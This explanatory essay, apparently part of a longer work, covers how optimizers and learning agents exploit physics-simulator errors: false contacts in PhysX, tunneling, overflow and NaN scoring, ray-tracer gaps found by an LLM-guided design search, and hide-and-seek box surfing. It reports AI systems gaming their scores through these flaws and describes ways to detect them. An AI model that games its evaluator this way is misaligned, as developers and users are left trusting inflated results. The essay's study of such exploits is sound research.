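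The error came from how PhysX measures the distance between two solid pieces. An algorithm called GJK uses small triangles to search for their closest points. Version 5.3.1 rejected any triangle with an area below about 1.7 square centimeters as too thin to use, whatever the size of the objects, and triangles from the small pieces of a thin basket wall can fall below that limit. The search then stopped early and returned the wrong points, and PhysX could select a face on the far side of the wall. It then reported the gap between the objects plus the thickness of the wall as overlap.

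PhysX 5.4.0 had already reduced the limit to about 0.06 square millimeters, but RoboTwin still used the older version. When Zhou and colleagues ran only PhysX's contact code on the recorded positions, the old limit reproduced all 20 false contacts they had traced. The new limit produced none of them and kept all four real contacts tested.

### How the engines compare

Zhou and colleagues compared how engines remove an overlap by releasing the same can from 300 positions in its basket, nearly all with a real overlap. They counted the can as thrown if it reached 1 m/s and moved at least 4 cm.

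| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Exit speed |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 m/s |
| PhysX, separation capped at 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s |
| PhysX, separation capped at 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s |
| MuJoCo, default | 5% | 0.56 m/s |
| MuJoCo, faster correction | 42% | 1.99 m/s |

Extra solver iterations nearly doubled the cans' exit speed, probably because the solver came closer to removing the whole overlap at once. Trying to fix the problem by making the solver more accurate in this way would therefore have made it worse.

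The settings matter at least as much as the engine. In a separate test with a 20 mm overlap, Bullet pushed the can out at 1.02 m/s by default, close to MuJoCo's 1.05 m/s. Raising Bullet's correction fraction to 0.8 increased its exit speed to 10.22 m/s.

Zhou and colleagues also ran 13 hard contact scenes in MuJoCo, PhysX and Rigid IPC, a slower research method that guarantees no step ends in an overlap. MuJoCo and Rigid IPC produced no impossible speeds. In PhysX, a heavy cube landed on a light one, sank 32 mm into it and launched it at 63 m/s, nearly five times the highest speed a fall in that scene could produce. The repaired triangle test made no difference because the cubes really did overlap.

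MuJoCo can also report false contacts. In one LIBERO episode, it reported an overlap of 243 mm between a mug and part of a microwave, although its own distance calculation gave a gap of 1.4 mm. The mug left the gripper at 1.57 m/s.

### What the repair changed

Zhou and colleagues then changed only the triangle limit in RoboTwin's copy of PhysX and ran LingBot-VA again on the five container tasks. It succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 in the original engine, and the number of episodes with an ejection fell from 12 to zero. A second policy, HyVLA, improved from 90 to 94. On 39 other tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded in 719 of 780 episodes, compared with 721 before, so the repair did not simply make every task easier.

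The repair also changed how policies ranked. Among five policies, HyVLA came first in the original engine but fourth on a real two-armed robot. In the repaired engine, the order matched the real robot's, apart from a tie for first place. Each policy had only 100 simulated episodes and 30 real trials, and some policies differed by a single success, so the match could partly be luck.

Capping the separation speed for entire episodes worked less well than correcting the false contact. The cap raised LingBot-VA's success rate on the can task but cut it from 90% to 50% on another basket task. The correction left ordinary contacts closer to those the policy had learned from.

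SimuGuard found two other kinds of contact error. In LIBERO, 650 of 2,000 stored starting scenes placed objects inside the floor or a table, some nearly 38 mm deep. MuJoCo pushed them out at up to 1.83 m/s, but they came to rest before the policy acted, and the scores hardly changed. In RoboLab, some objects stayed attached to a gripper after it had opened. A separate rule flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes for this. The researchers checked 20 of those and confirmed that the object stuck to the gripper or passed through it in 10. They have not fixed the cause. This error could help a policy that is scored on keeping hold of an object, because the policy would not need to grip it.

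### How well the detector works

The detector's precision, the share of its flags that are real errors, varies greatly between benchmarks. On RoboTwin's can task, five robotics engineers watched 40 flagged clips without knowing where they came from and judged 37 physically implausible. They found nothing implausible in 20 clips chosen to look suspicious.

Only 26% of flagged episodes on RoboLab and 30% on RoboDojo contained a real error. Many false flags on RoboLab came from a shelf rack sliding on a table and from objects dropping at the start of an episode. In 200 unflagged episodes from these two benchmarks, a reviewer found only one error that the detector had missed. Zhou and colleagues give no precision for LIBERO or RoboCasa, where ejections were rare, occurring in 2 of 400 episodes and 5 of 300 respectively.

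With precision this low, the detector is more useful for choosing episodes for a person to watch than for scoring a policy automatically. A training program that discarded every flagged RoboLab episode would discard almost three sound episodes for each faulty one.

### Successes that depended on an ejection

Ejections mostly hurt the policies, but not always. On the five container tasks, 19 of LingBot-VA's 216 successes included an ejection, and usually the can flew up and landed back in the basket. Zhou and colleagues replayed the recorded actions from each of these episodes but capped the ejected object's separation speed for a fraction of a second. Ten of the 19 then failed. The same cap changed no outcome in 133 episodes without an ejection, so the cap alone does not explain the failures. The policy might still have succeeded if it could have reacted to the can's actual position, which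 a replay of fixed actions does not allow.

Zhou and colleagues did not train any policy on these scores, so the effect of selecting for such successes is an inference. A score that records only whether the can ended up in the basket gives a lucky bounce the same credit as a careful placement. If developers retrained LingBot-VA on its own successful episodes, the training data would include those ten as good examples.

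Selection would probably discourage ejections on average. Of the 59 episodes that contained one, 19 succeeded as run and 30 in the corrected replay, so a policy that avoided the thin walls would score better. But an optimizer could still exploit an ejection that helps every time, as the collision error did for Sims's jumpers.

Whether an optimizer finds a lucky bounce depends on how repeatable the bounce is. LingBot-VA's actions vary from run to run, and on the can task 15 of 37 starting scenes led to success in some runs and failure in others, so a lucky bounce would be hard to learn. Trajectory optimization can replay the same movements from the same start, so it would get the same bounce each time and could refine it.

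A mild form of selection already affects RoboTwin's results, because the benchmark scores policies only on starting scenes where its own scripted demonstration succeeds. On the can task it skipped 22 scenes, and in 16 of them an ejection had occurred during the demonstration. Thirteen of those 16 demonstrations succeeded once Zhou and colleagues capped the separation speed. RoboTwin had therefore been discarding scenes because of errors in its physics, so the researchers' count of ejections in scored episodes probably understates how often the error occurs.

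## What can an agent do between two time steps?

The contact errors described so far began when the collision code reported an overlap, correctly or not. A simulator can also miss a contact entirely, as in what programmers call tunneling, when an object such as a ball passes through a wall between two collision checks.

### How fast a ball has to go

Suppose a ball of diameter *d* flies straight at a wall of thickness *w*. The ball overlaps the wall while its center is anywhere between *d*/2 in front of the wall and *d*/2 behind it, a stretch of length *d + w*. In one step the ball moves *vh*. If that is more than the length of the stretch, the ball can be in front of the wall at one check and behind it at the next. The speed it has to exceed is

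*v = (d + w) / h*

A 2 cm ball can pass through a 5 mm wall within one 4 ms time step if it moves at 6.25 m/s, a speed it reaches by falling two meters. With a step of 1/60 s, it needs only 1.5 m/s, which it reaches by falling 11 cm.

A ball above this speed does not always get through. At 10 m/s the checks come 40 mm apart, and the wall stops the ball only if one of them lands in the 25 mm stretch, which depends on where the ball started. With random starting points, the wall stops the ball 62.5% of the time, so a person testing the simulator would see the wall fail sometimes. An optimizer that can repeat a throw exactly can get the ball through every time by moving the starting point by at most 25 mm.

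Slower balls can also pass through the wall if the engine corrects overlaps by the shortest route. If the ball's center is already past the middle of the wall when a check first finds the ball inside it, the shortest way out is through the far side. The ball needs to move only 12.5 mm in a step for this to happen, which requires a speed of about 3.1 m/s.

### Checking the path as well as its ends

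Continuous collision detection examines the path between two checks. The program sweeps a sphere the size of the ball along the line from the old position to the new one and computes when it first touches something. A ball that is 10 mm from the wall and moving at 10 m/s touches it 1 ms into the step. The engine can stop the ball there and simulate the remaining 3 ms separately. Or it can limit the ball's speed in advance to 2.5 m/s, so that the ball just reaches the wall as the step ends.

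Sweeps take computing time, so engines commonly leave them off unless the user turns them on for particular objects. A simple sweep also ignores rotation. If a rod one meter long spins about its center at 20 rad/s, each tip moves 40 mm in a 4 ms step, but the center stays still, so the sweep detects no motion. Rigid IPC, the research method that never ends a step with objects overlapping, also accounts for rotation, which is part of why it is slow.

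Even after the engine detects a contact, the contact solver has to supply the force that stops the body, and a strong motor may push a thin limb through a wall that the engine models as slightly soft. Some programs, especially games, also move a character by assigning it a new position, and a sweep based on its velocity will miss these jumps.

Something similar may have happened in Obstacle Tower, a 3D game for testing reinforcement learning agents where some doors need a key. One user found that an agent had learned to pass through the locked doors instead of fetching the key. Another participant called this a bug and asked whether it also happened at normal speed or only in the game's fast mode. Fast mode would make tunneling easier if it moved the agent farther between collision checks. Tunneling is a plausible explanation, but it can't be confirmed without knowing the agent's speed and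 the thickness of the doors.

### A body that set its own time step

In all these examples the designer chose the time step. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots, built from small deformable cells, in a simulator that set the step automatically. According to Lehman and colleagues, it saved computation by using a rule of thumb that treated creatures with more cells as less stable and simulated them in shorter steps.

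The creatures evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them a long time step. Their lowest cells could then sink into the ground before the program detected a collision. The engine pushed the cells back up, which gave the creatures free energy, and they vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

A cell moving down at speed *v* can be up to *vh* deep in the ground when the program first detects contact, where *h* is the length of the time step. A step ten times as long therefore allows ten times the depth. If the ground pushes back like a spring, the energy stored in the contact grows with the square of the depth, so it can be up to 100 times as large. How much of that energy the creature keeps depends on the integrator. Lehman and colleagues give no speeds or vibration frequencies, so the actual gain is unknown.

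Cheney's robots could reduce the accuracy of the physics that determined their scores by losing cells, whereas Sims's swimmers had to find movements for which a given integrator was too crude. Mutations that remove cells are easy to find, and the error could grow gradually because each lost cell could lengthen the time step a little more.

The researchers increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum creature size and changed how the simulator calculated the time step. Only the last change addresses the cause directly. Using one time step for the whole population, short enough for any allowed body, would prevent a creature's body from affecting the step length, but most simulations would run more slowly than necessary. The same concern applies to any setting that a simulator derives from the candidate, such as mesh fineness.

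### Commands that flip at every decision

An agent that can't change its body or the simulator's time step can still time its movements to the simulator's clock. With 2 ms steps and a new command every ten steps, the agent chooses a command 50 times a second. If it reverses the command every time, it completes 25 cycles a second, the fastest rhythm it can produce. Engineers call switching between the two extreme commands bang-bang control.

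Flipping a command back and forth can help an agent if it shakes a limb at a frequency that the integrator handles badly. It can also produce a vibration gait, in which the feet press down as they push backward and lift slightly as they return. Small toys with bristles for legs move this way, so a vibration gait is not necessarily an exploit. It is suspicious if it depends on the simulator's time step. If the command flips at every physics step, a foot may alternate between two positions, one pressed against the ground and one clear of it, and the simulator computes nothing in between. A real foot has to move through the space between them and may drag on the way.

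There is also an innocent reason for extreme commands. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, derive it from optimal control theory. Let the command *a* range from −1 to 1, and suppose that it affects the motion in proportion to its size, as a motor torque does. If the reward depends only on the state of the robot, the value of a command at any instant is a constant plus

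*k a*

where *k* measures how much a push in that direction improves future reward. A straight line is highest at one of its ends, so the best command is 1 when *k* is positive and −1 when it is negative. If the designer subtracts a penalty of *a*², the value becomes *ka − a*², which peaks at *a = k*/2, and gentle commands are best whenever *k* is small.

Seyde and colleagues restricted agents to the two extreme commands for each joint, using four learning algorithms on standard simulated tasks. The restricted agents generally did as well as agents that could choose any command in the range, and the unrestricted agents often drifted to the extremes anyway. A policy that switches its motors back and forth between extremes may therefore be a correct solution to the problem its designer posed.

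Agents in other studies also favor fast commands. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes trained agents whose commands were "akin to a binary step response" and oscillated at high frequency. In *Athena-WBC* (2026), a humanoid controller trained without smoothness terms had more high-frequency energy in its commands than the baseline controller on 4,309 of 4,319 motion clips. Neither result shows that the agents gained from an error in the physics.

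### Experiments that change the clock

To test whether a trained behavior depends on the simulator's numerics, one can rerun it with a different physics step while sending the same commands at the same times. Changing the control rate is a less specific test because it also changes how often the agent can react, which can affect even a sound policy.

Seyde and colleagues cut the control rate to a tenth of normal for a pole balanced on a cart, a fifth for a two-legged walker and a quarter for a four-legged robot. Two-valued policies, which can issue only extreme commands, were about as robust to the change as ordinary ones. But the ordinary policies also leaned toward the extremes, so this comparison is a weak test of whether extreme commands make a policy more sensitive to the control rate.

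Some policies work just as well when they issue commands less often. In *Learning Stabilizing Control Policies for a Tensegrity Hopper with Augmented Random Search* (2020), a policy for a hopping robot held together by cables in tension learned at 1,000 commands a second and performed as well at 500. In *Combining RL and IL using a dynamic, performance-based modulation over learning signals* (2024), however, a wheeled robot did noticeably worse at 5 commands a second than at 50. The simulated robot skidded more than the real one and drifted when the policy alternated between left and right turns, so it ran into obstacles. The inaccurate physics hurt the agent, and a faster control rate let it correct the drift.

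Other experiments retrain the agent at each setting, which mostly measures how easily it learns. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) trained simulated bodies in PyBullet and varied how many steps each command lasted, with ten runs per experiment. The walker and the one-legged hopper learned best with a new command at every step, the four-legged ant with one every two steps, and the humanoid with one every three or four. The HalfCheetah body was not very sensitive to the setting. In *RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion* (2026), legged robots trained at a badly chosen rate often learned to stand still.

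In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) retrained a MuJoCo humanoid with a physics step of 1/60 s (16.7 ms), where the standard setup divides each 15 ms between decisions into five smaller steps. Joint acceleration, their measure of jerky movement, became nearly five times worse across three runs. They attribute this to spikes in the contact forces that the smaller steps had averaged out. They also report that the control rate stayed the same, but a 16.7 ms step does not fit into a 15 ms interval, so the rate must have changed at least slightly. Because they retrained the humanoid, the result does not show how one fixed behavior responds to a coarser step.

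None of these experiments reran a known exploit at several step sizes. Halving the step to 2 ms would make the ball flying at 10 m/s move 20 mm per step, too little to jump over the 25 mm stretch, although overlap correction might still push it out the far side. Other contact exploits could get stronger, since halving the step can double the speed at which overlapping bodies separate. If changing the step size changes the score a lot in either direction, the behavior is therefore worth examining more closely.

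### Letting the estimated error set the step

Error-controlled stepping shortens the time step when the motion becomes hard to compute. Engineering software has long used it, but it was too slow for most robotics because stiff contacts forced it to take tiny steps. *CENIC* (Kurtz and Castro, 2025) presents a version fast enough for robots. The method computes each step twice, once as a full step and once as two half steps, and estimates the error as the largest difference between the two sets of positions. If the error is within a tolerance chosen by the user, the method keeps the result of the half steps. Otherwise it discards both results and tries again with a shorter step.

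A ball falling from rest shows why the difference is informative. Over 20 ms it should fall 1.96 mm. When nothing is in contact, CENIC's method reduces to semi-implicit Euler, which gives 3.92 mm in one full step and 2.94 mm in two half steps. The two answers differ by 0.98 mm, which is also the actual error of the half-step answer. If the tolerance is 0.1 mm, CENIC rejects the step. The error grows with the square of the step, so the new step is

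*h* new = *h* × √(tolerance / estimated error)

This gives about 6.4 ms, which CENIC reduces by a further 10% for safety.

Kurtz and Castro tested the method on a recorded task in which a robot drops kitchen utensils and a mug into a thin-walled bin, then tips them onto a wire dish rack. With fixed time steps, objects tended to rattle or pass through each other. The table gives simulation speed relative to real time.

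| Setting | Speed | Obvious errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed step, 10 ms | 180% | Yes |
| Fixed step, 2 ms | 43% | Yes |
| Fixed step, 1 ms | 21% | No |
| Error control, tolerance 0.01 | 463% | Yes |
| Error control, tolerance 0.001 | 342% | No |
| Error control, tolerance 0.0001 | 132% | No |

Error control at a tolerance of 0.001 produced a clean result about 16 times as fast as a fixed step did, because it takes long steps while little is happening. In another test, a suction gripper simulated with a fixed 10 ms step pulled a box into itself, while CENIC kept the two apart.

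CENIC's step size depends on what the robot does, as it did with Cheney's creatures, but difficult motion now shortens the step, which removes the simplest way to exploit a coarse step. However, CENIC estimates its error by comparing two computations, and both can be wrong in the same way. It checks surface positions twice per step, at the start and at the halfway point. In an otherwise quiet scene, a 2 cm ball flying at 10 m/s covers 200 mm in a 20 ms step, so it moves 100 mm between checks. If it passes through a 5 mm wall between those checks, neither computation includes the impact. The two results differ by only 0.98 mm, due to gravity, so CENIC accepts the step if the tolerance is 1 mm.

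This example is an inference from the algorithm, but Kurtz and Castro acknowledge that CENIC does not guarantee that thin objects stay apart. They say a tighter tolerance tends to fix the problem, and advise setting it slightly below the size of the smallest feature in the scene. A 1 mm tolerance is already below the thickness of a 5 mm wall, so the advice helps with typical motion but does not prevent an optimizer from timing a throw to fall between checks. Continuous collision detection would address this gap.

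The tolerance also applies to each step separately. At 5.7 ms per step, a ten-second run has about 1,750 steps. If each step had an error of just under 0.1 mm and all the errors pointed forward, they would add up to about 17 cm. Many of these errors would probably cancel in ordinary motion, but an optimizer that rewards distance favors movements in which they don't.

CENIC's estimate also leaves out velocities, because their sudden jumps at impact would force very short steps. Kurtz and Castro chose this method over one that conserved energy better but ran 5 to 20 times slower in their test, reasoning that robotics rarely needs strict energy conservation. That choice is reasonable for replaying a recorded task, but riskier when an optimizer can repeat any bounce that returns slightly too much energy.

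## What happens when the computer's numbers overflow or run out of digits?

Computers add and multiply only approximately, but every method described so far, including CENIC's error control, assumes that they do so exactly. The rounding errors are usually much smaller than the errors of a time step or a contact solver, though they become large in a few situations.

### A moving body that stays where it is

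A floating-point number works like scientific notation. The computer stores a sign, a fixed number of significant digits, and an exponent that sets the position of the point. Single precision, the common 32-bit format, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits, or about sixteen decimal digits.

Because the number of digits is fixed, the gap between neighboring numbers grows with their size, doubling at every power of two. In single precision, positions just over 1 m from the origin are about 0.0001 mm apart. At 1 km the gap is 0.06 mm, and at 1,000 km it is 6.25 cm.

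Suppose a body 1,000 km from the origin has a velocity of 1 m/s away from it, and the time step is 10 ms. Each step should add 1 cm to the body's position, but the next position the computer can store is 6.25 cm farther out, so the result rounds back to the current position. This happens at every step, so the body never moves despite its velocity.

Rounding can also make a body move too fast. At 3.2 m/s the body should move 3.2 cm per step, which is slightly more than half the gap, so the position rounds up and the body covers 6.25 m per second. A score based on distance would nearly double. The energy residual would stay at zero, because the program computes kinetic energy from the velocity, which is still 3.2 m/s.

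Contact errors begin at shorter distances from the origin. At 100 km, adjacent single-precision numbers are 7.8 mm apart, so rounding can push a box up to 3.9 mm into a wall it should only touch. A contact solver that removes this overlap in one 4 ms step throws the box back at about 1 m/s. The Godot game engine's manual page *Large world coordinates* warns of physics glitches that appear only far from the origin. It describes single precision as acceptable for a game played on foot in an area of about 8 by 8 km around the origin, where the gap between adjacent numbers is at most a quarter of a millimeter. Double precision would shrink the gap at 1,000 km to about a ten-millionth of a millimeter, but Godot's *Large world coordinates demo* notes that the official builds leave it out because it is slower.

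Robots in training rarely travel far enough for these errors to matter. A search could still exploit them if nothing in the simulated world stops a body from moving far away, especially if another error has already made the body very fast.

### What happens at the top of the range

The exponent is limited too. The largest number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸ in single precision and about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ in double precision. A larger result overflows and becomes infinity under the standard for floating-point arithmetic. Operations on infinity that have no sensible answer, such as infinity minus infinity, return a special value called NaN, for "not a number".

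Any test of whether NaN is larger than, smaller than or equal to something comes out false. A program that subtracts points when the force is above a limit will therefore subtract nothing when the force is NaN.

Integers, by contrast, wrap around in many programming languages when they grow too large, like a car's odometer returning to zero. Lehman and colleagues describe an agent that found a bug in the Atari game Q*bert and scored so many points that the game's counter, which only goes up to 99,999, rolled over many times.

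### Feldt's aircraft brakes

The best-known overflow exploit comes from Robert Feldt, who used simulated evolution in 1997 to write programs that brake aircraft as they land. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the program sets the brake pressure on the drums. According to Lehman and colleagues, evolution almost immediately produced nearly perfect programs, even for heavy bombers. The programs commanded a force so large that the number overflowed and rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore calculated no strain on the aircraft, cable or pilot, which earned the programs a perfect score.

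That would be normal for an integer, but a floating-point number should have become infinite. The paper that Lehman and colleagues cite, *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998), says that the evolved programs calculated with floating-point numbers and that the simulator had been converted from C to Java, which follows the floating-point standard. The paper does not mention the exploit or give the format of the simulator's own variables.

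Feldt had described the fault himself in *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms* (2002). He reported that the evolved programs returned NaN at a particular point in the simulation and that the simulator did not handle it correctly. The aircraft then reached its goal "without expending any energy".

The 2002 account is probably right, because it was written much closer to the event and fits the number format. Feldt also co-authored the later account, so the two accounts reflect one person's memory at two dates. The later account makes another small mistake by putting the brakes on an aircraft carrier, when the 1998 paper puts them on a runway. Both accounts could still be partly true, because Java turns NaN into zero when it converts a floating-point number to an integer, but Feldt does not report in any of his papers that the simulator did this.

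The scoring rules in the 1998 paper suggest how NaN could have earned a perfect score, which was a total penalty of zero. A program received penalties if the aircraft ran past 335 m, if the force on the cable exceeded 360 kilonewtons, or if the pilot's deceleration exceeded 2.8 times gravity. If the position, force and deceleration all became NaN, each of these tests would be false and the penalty would be zero.

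An evolved program can easily produce a NaN if it can use exponentials and sines, as it could in half of the settings that Feldt published. The exponential of 1,000 is about 10⁴³⁴, which overflows to infinity even in double precision, and the sine of infinity is NaN.

The whole population soon used the exploit. Feldt found the fault by tracing a simulated landing, then fixed it, reviewed the simulator for similar faults and restarted the experiment. The problem was hard without the exploit. In the published results, Feldt tested 80 evolved programs on 10,000 landings each, and the best of them still failed 392.

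### Tolerances

Rounding makes exact comparison unreliable. In double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 does not equal 0.3. Programmers therefore treat two quantities as equal if they differ by less than a small tolerance, and two surfaces as touching if the gap between them is small enough. PhysX's limit on thin triangles, which caused the can to fly out of its basket, was a fixed threshold of this sort.

A tolerance is harmless as long as real differences are larger than it, but a search may favor cases where they are not. *Automating Idealness Proofs for Binary Programs with Application to Rectangle Packing* (2026) describes this in Gurobi, a commercial optimization program. The smaller the researchers made the margin in their conditions, the more easily Gurobi could exploit its own tolerances and return a false solution, so they kept the margin large.

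*Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (2026), a paper about software that checks statistical formulas by evaluating them, gives an example where a real difference halves each time a parameter increases by one. A check with a tolerance of one in a million misses the difference once the parameter reaches 19. A smaller tolerance delays this, but rounding eventually hides the difference anyway.

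### Solar panels that cast no shadow

*Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026) describes a search that found two exploits, one after the other. The goal was a fixed solar structure that would collect more energy in a day than a flat panel. The search system, ERA, has a language model rewrite a short program that outputs the corners of triangular panels. ERA scores each design in a simulator and builds on the better ones.

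The simulator models the sun's path over Boston through one June day, in six-minute steps. It divides every panel into small cells and traces a ray from the center of each cell toward the sun. If the ray hits another panel, the cell is in shadow. The simulator also traces reflected light for one bounce. It computes only light, so panels have no weight and need no supports.

The first designs were about four times as good as a flat panel, but some of their panels floated in midair, letting sunlight pass under them to the panels below. The arithmetic was correct, but there was no requirement that the panels be connected. Google's coding agent Antigravity identified the problem and proposed a check that starts at the panels on the ground and moves from panel to panel through shared corners. If it can't reach every panel, the design receives a heavy penalty. The check doesn't test whether the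 structure would hold, so a large panel hanging from one corner would presumably pass.

ERA's next high-scoring designs contained slivers less than a millimeter thick and stacks of overlapping panels. The ray tracer failed to register these as obstacles, so several panels could absorb the same sunlight. Brenner and colleagues attribute this to the ray tracer's discrete steps and floating-point checks.

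Rounding alone probably can't explain it. They describe a space 20 m wide, where even single-precision positions are at most 0.002 mm apart, much finer than the gaps in these designs. A tolerance seems more likely. Rounding may place the start of a ray slightly below the surface of the panel it leaves, so that the ray hits the same panel. Ray tracers commonly prevent this by ignoring any hit within a short distance of the start. Suppose that distance is 1 mm and a design stacks ten panels 0.1 mm apart. With the sun overhead, every panel in the stack counts as fully lit, and the stack collects ten times the energy it should.

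The error could also come from the spacing of the rays. A sliver that lies between two rays collects light over its own area but shades nothing. If slivers were placed at random, rays would hit some and miss others, and the shadows would be about right on average. But a search can keep the placements that the rays miss. Brenner and colleagues do not give the tolerance or the number format, so it is unclear which mechanism mattered more.

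ERA proposed designs and the simulator scored them. Antigravity and a human expert then looked for designs that broke the laws of physics, Antigravity rewrote the simulator or the scoring rules to exclude them, and the cycle repeated. The patches included penalties for overlapping panels. They also included a strict boundary, because some designs had avoided shadows by moving outside the permitted space.

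The table lists the designs that survived. The area limits are multiples of the flat panel's area, and the open cube is an earlier human design.

| Design | Area limit | Energy per day | Compared with flat panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1 | 1,012 mWh | 1.00 |
| High table | 3 | 2,012 mWh | 1.99 |
| Open cube | 5 | 2,265 mWh | 2.24 |
| Cavity open to the south | 5 | 2,331 mWh | 2.30 |
| Tilted waffle | 20 | 2,314 mWh | 2.29 |

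The high table has two vertical walls, facing east and west, under a flat roof. It uses 40% less panel area than the open cube and collects 89% as much energy, which may be the most useful result. At equal area, the search beat the human design by only 2.9%, and most of the original fourfold gain had come from the physics.

Brenner and colleagues suggest that the waffle's result may be evidence of a physical ceiling. But the south-facing cavity also satisfies the waffle's looser area limit, so the waffle's lower score shows mainly that the search missed a better design. The absolute numbers also look inconsistent with the description. By the paper's formulas, a flat panel with the reported peak power of 123 milliwatts would be about 3.5 cm wide, not 20 m. This discrepancy does not affect the comparisons between designs.

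The loop removes only the exploits that the agent or the expert recognizes. Floating panels are obvious in a picture, but a design that gained 3% from a gap in the ray tracer would just look good, and 3% is about the margin over the open cube. Brenner and colleagues don't report building the winners or testing them in a second ray tracer, either of which would help show whether the gains are real.

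### Computing with underflow

Floating-point numbers also have a lower limit on size. The smallest positive single-precision number with full precision is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 10⁻³⁸. Smaller numbers, called denormals, have fewer digits, and some software replaces them with zero to run faster, which is called underflow.

In OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017), Jakob Foerster explains how he used underflow to make a neural network with only linear layers compute nonlinear functions. Neural networks normally alternate linear layers, which only multiply and add, with nonlinear functions. Without the nonlinear functions, any stack of layers is mathematically equivalent to a single layer and can compute only linear functions.

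Near 10⁻³⁸, however, addition is no longer linear. If *m* is the smallest full number, the correct sum of 2.5*m*, −1.6*m* and *m* is 1.9*m*. If the computer adds the first two numbers first, it gets 0.9*m*, replaces that with zero, and ends with *m*. If it adds the last two first, it gets −0.6*m*, replaces that with zero, and ends with 2.5*m*.

Foerster scaled a linear network's signals down into this range and trained it to recognize handwritten digits. With backpropagation, the usual training method, a linear network got 92% of new digits right. With evolution strategies, which change the network's weights at random and keep the changes that improve the score, the scaled network got 96.7%.

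The training method mattered because backpropagation calculates weight changes from the ideal formulas, which do not include underflow. Evolution strategies use the score of the program as it actually runs, including its rounding. The same should be true of any optimizer that treats a physics simulator as a black box. However, Foerster chose the scale deliberately, so evolution did not have to discover the range where underflow happens.

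Foerster later co-wrote *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025), which uses such an effect deliberately. The researchers left out the usual nonlinear functions and relied instead on the clipping of 8-bit integers at the ends of their range.

### The same program on two computers

Foerster's network would probably lose its advantage on a system that keeps denormal numbers. TensorFlow, the software he used, turned them off in most operations, while NVIDIA's matrix library left them on.

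The order of operations also differs between machines. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ in double precision. Working from left to right, the computer rounds away the 1 and gets zero, but if it subtracts 2⁵³ before adding 1, it gets 1. A graphics processor may add the forces on a body in whatever order its parallel calculations finish, so even two runs on the same machine can differ in the last digit.

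Contact can magnify such differences, because a tiny change in position can determine whether a corner hits or misses. If a difference of 0.0001 mm doubles every tenth of a second, it grows to 10 cm in two seconds. An exploit that depends on one precise collision may therefore fail on another computer. Exploits based on NaN or on a loose tolerance should work on other computers too, since they do not depend on the last digit.

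### Checking the winner with exact numbers

AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model improves programs, also finds loopholes when mathematicians use it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that it exploited checks that tested only separate points when a condition, such as a function being positive, had to hold everywhere. A ray tracer that uses spaced rays has the same weakness.

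*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) shows one way to ensure that a result doesn't come from rounding error. The search runs in ordinary floating-point numbers, and the researchers then convert the final solution to exact fractions and recompute everything from them. Where a logarithm can't be written as an exact fraction, they use a fraction that is a conservative bound.

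Exact fractions are impractical for most physics simulations because the number of digits can double at every step. At that rate, a ten-digit number would grow to about ten billion digits after 30 steps, and simulating ten seconds of walking takes thousands of steps. A more practical test is to rerun the winning behavior in double precision. If the score drops sharply, the behavior probably depended on rounding, or on a collision too delicate to repeat. If the score holds, a tolerance could still be responsible, because programs often keep the same tolerance in both formats.

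## What does a simulator let an agent have for free?

A simulator can solve its equations perfectly and still allow behavior that no real machine could copy, because the equations leave something out. The solar panels could hang in midair because the simulator gave them no weight. In robotics, the omissions are mostly limits on motors, batteries and gears. Halving the time step or switching to double precision does not expose these exploits, because they don't depend on numerical error. Energy also balances, since *W* includes pushes that no real actuator could deliver.

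### Surfing, escaping and removing the ramps

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a MuJoCo world of walls, boxes and ramps. The agents are spheres that can push themselves around, grab nearby objects and lock them in place. The hiders get a head start, during which neither team scores. At each step after that, the hiders score 1 if no seeker can see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers score the reverse.

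After about 25 million games, the hiders were building forts out of boxes. Another 75 million games later, the seekers had learned to use ramps to climb in, and 10 million after that, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there. Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end there. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box and ride it to the fort. Baker told Inverse, a news site, that this "box surfing" was probably the team's biggest surprise.

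Agents can push themselves along without touching the ground, so a seeker standing on a box can grip it, push itself forward and take the box along. A real rider can push only against the box, so whatever force moves the rider forward also pushes the box backward equally. At best, the rider can scoot the box along in jerks.

Suppose the seeker and the box each have a mass of 10 kg, the seeker pushes itself with a force of 100 newtons, and friction with the floor resists with 59 newtons. After two seconds they have moved 4.1 m and are traveling at 4.1 m/s. The push has done 411 joules of work. Friction has dissipated 242 joules and 169 remain as kinetic energy, so the residual is zero. But the push is an external force, as if someone outside the world were towing the seeker on a rope. Such a force can supply any amount of energy, and its power grows with speed, from 100 watts at 1 m/s to 400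 watts at 4 m/s.

Baker and colleagues report no change to the physics in response. Instead, the hiders learned to lock the boxes before building their fort, although teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all. A corrected simulator would let agents push only while standing on something, and would apply the opposite force to that object or surface.

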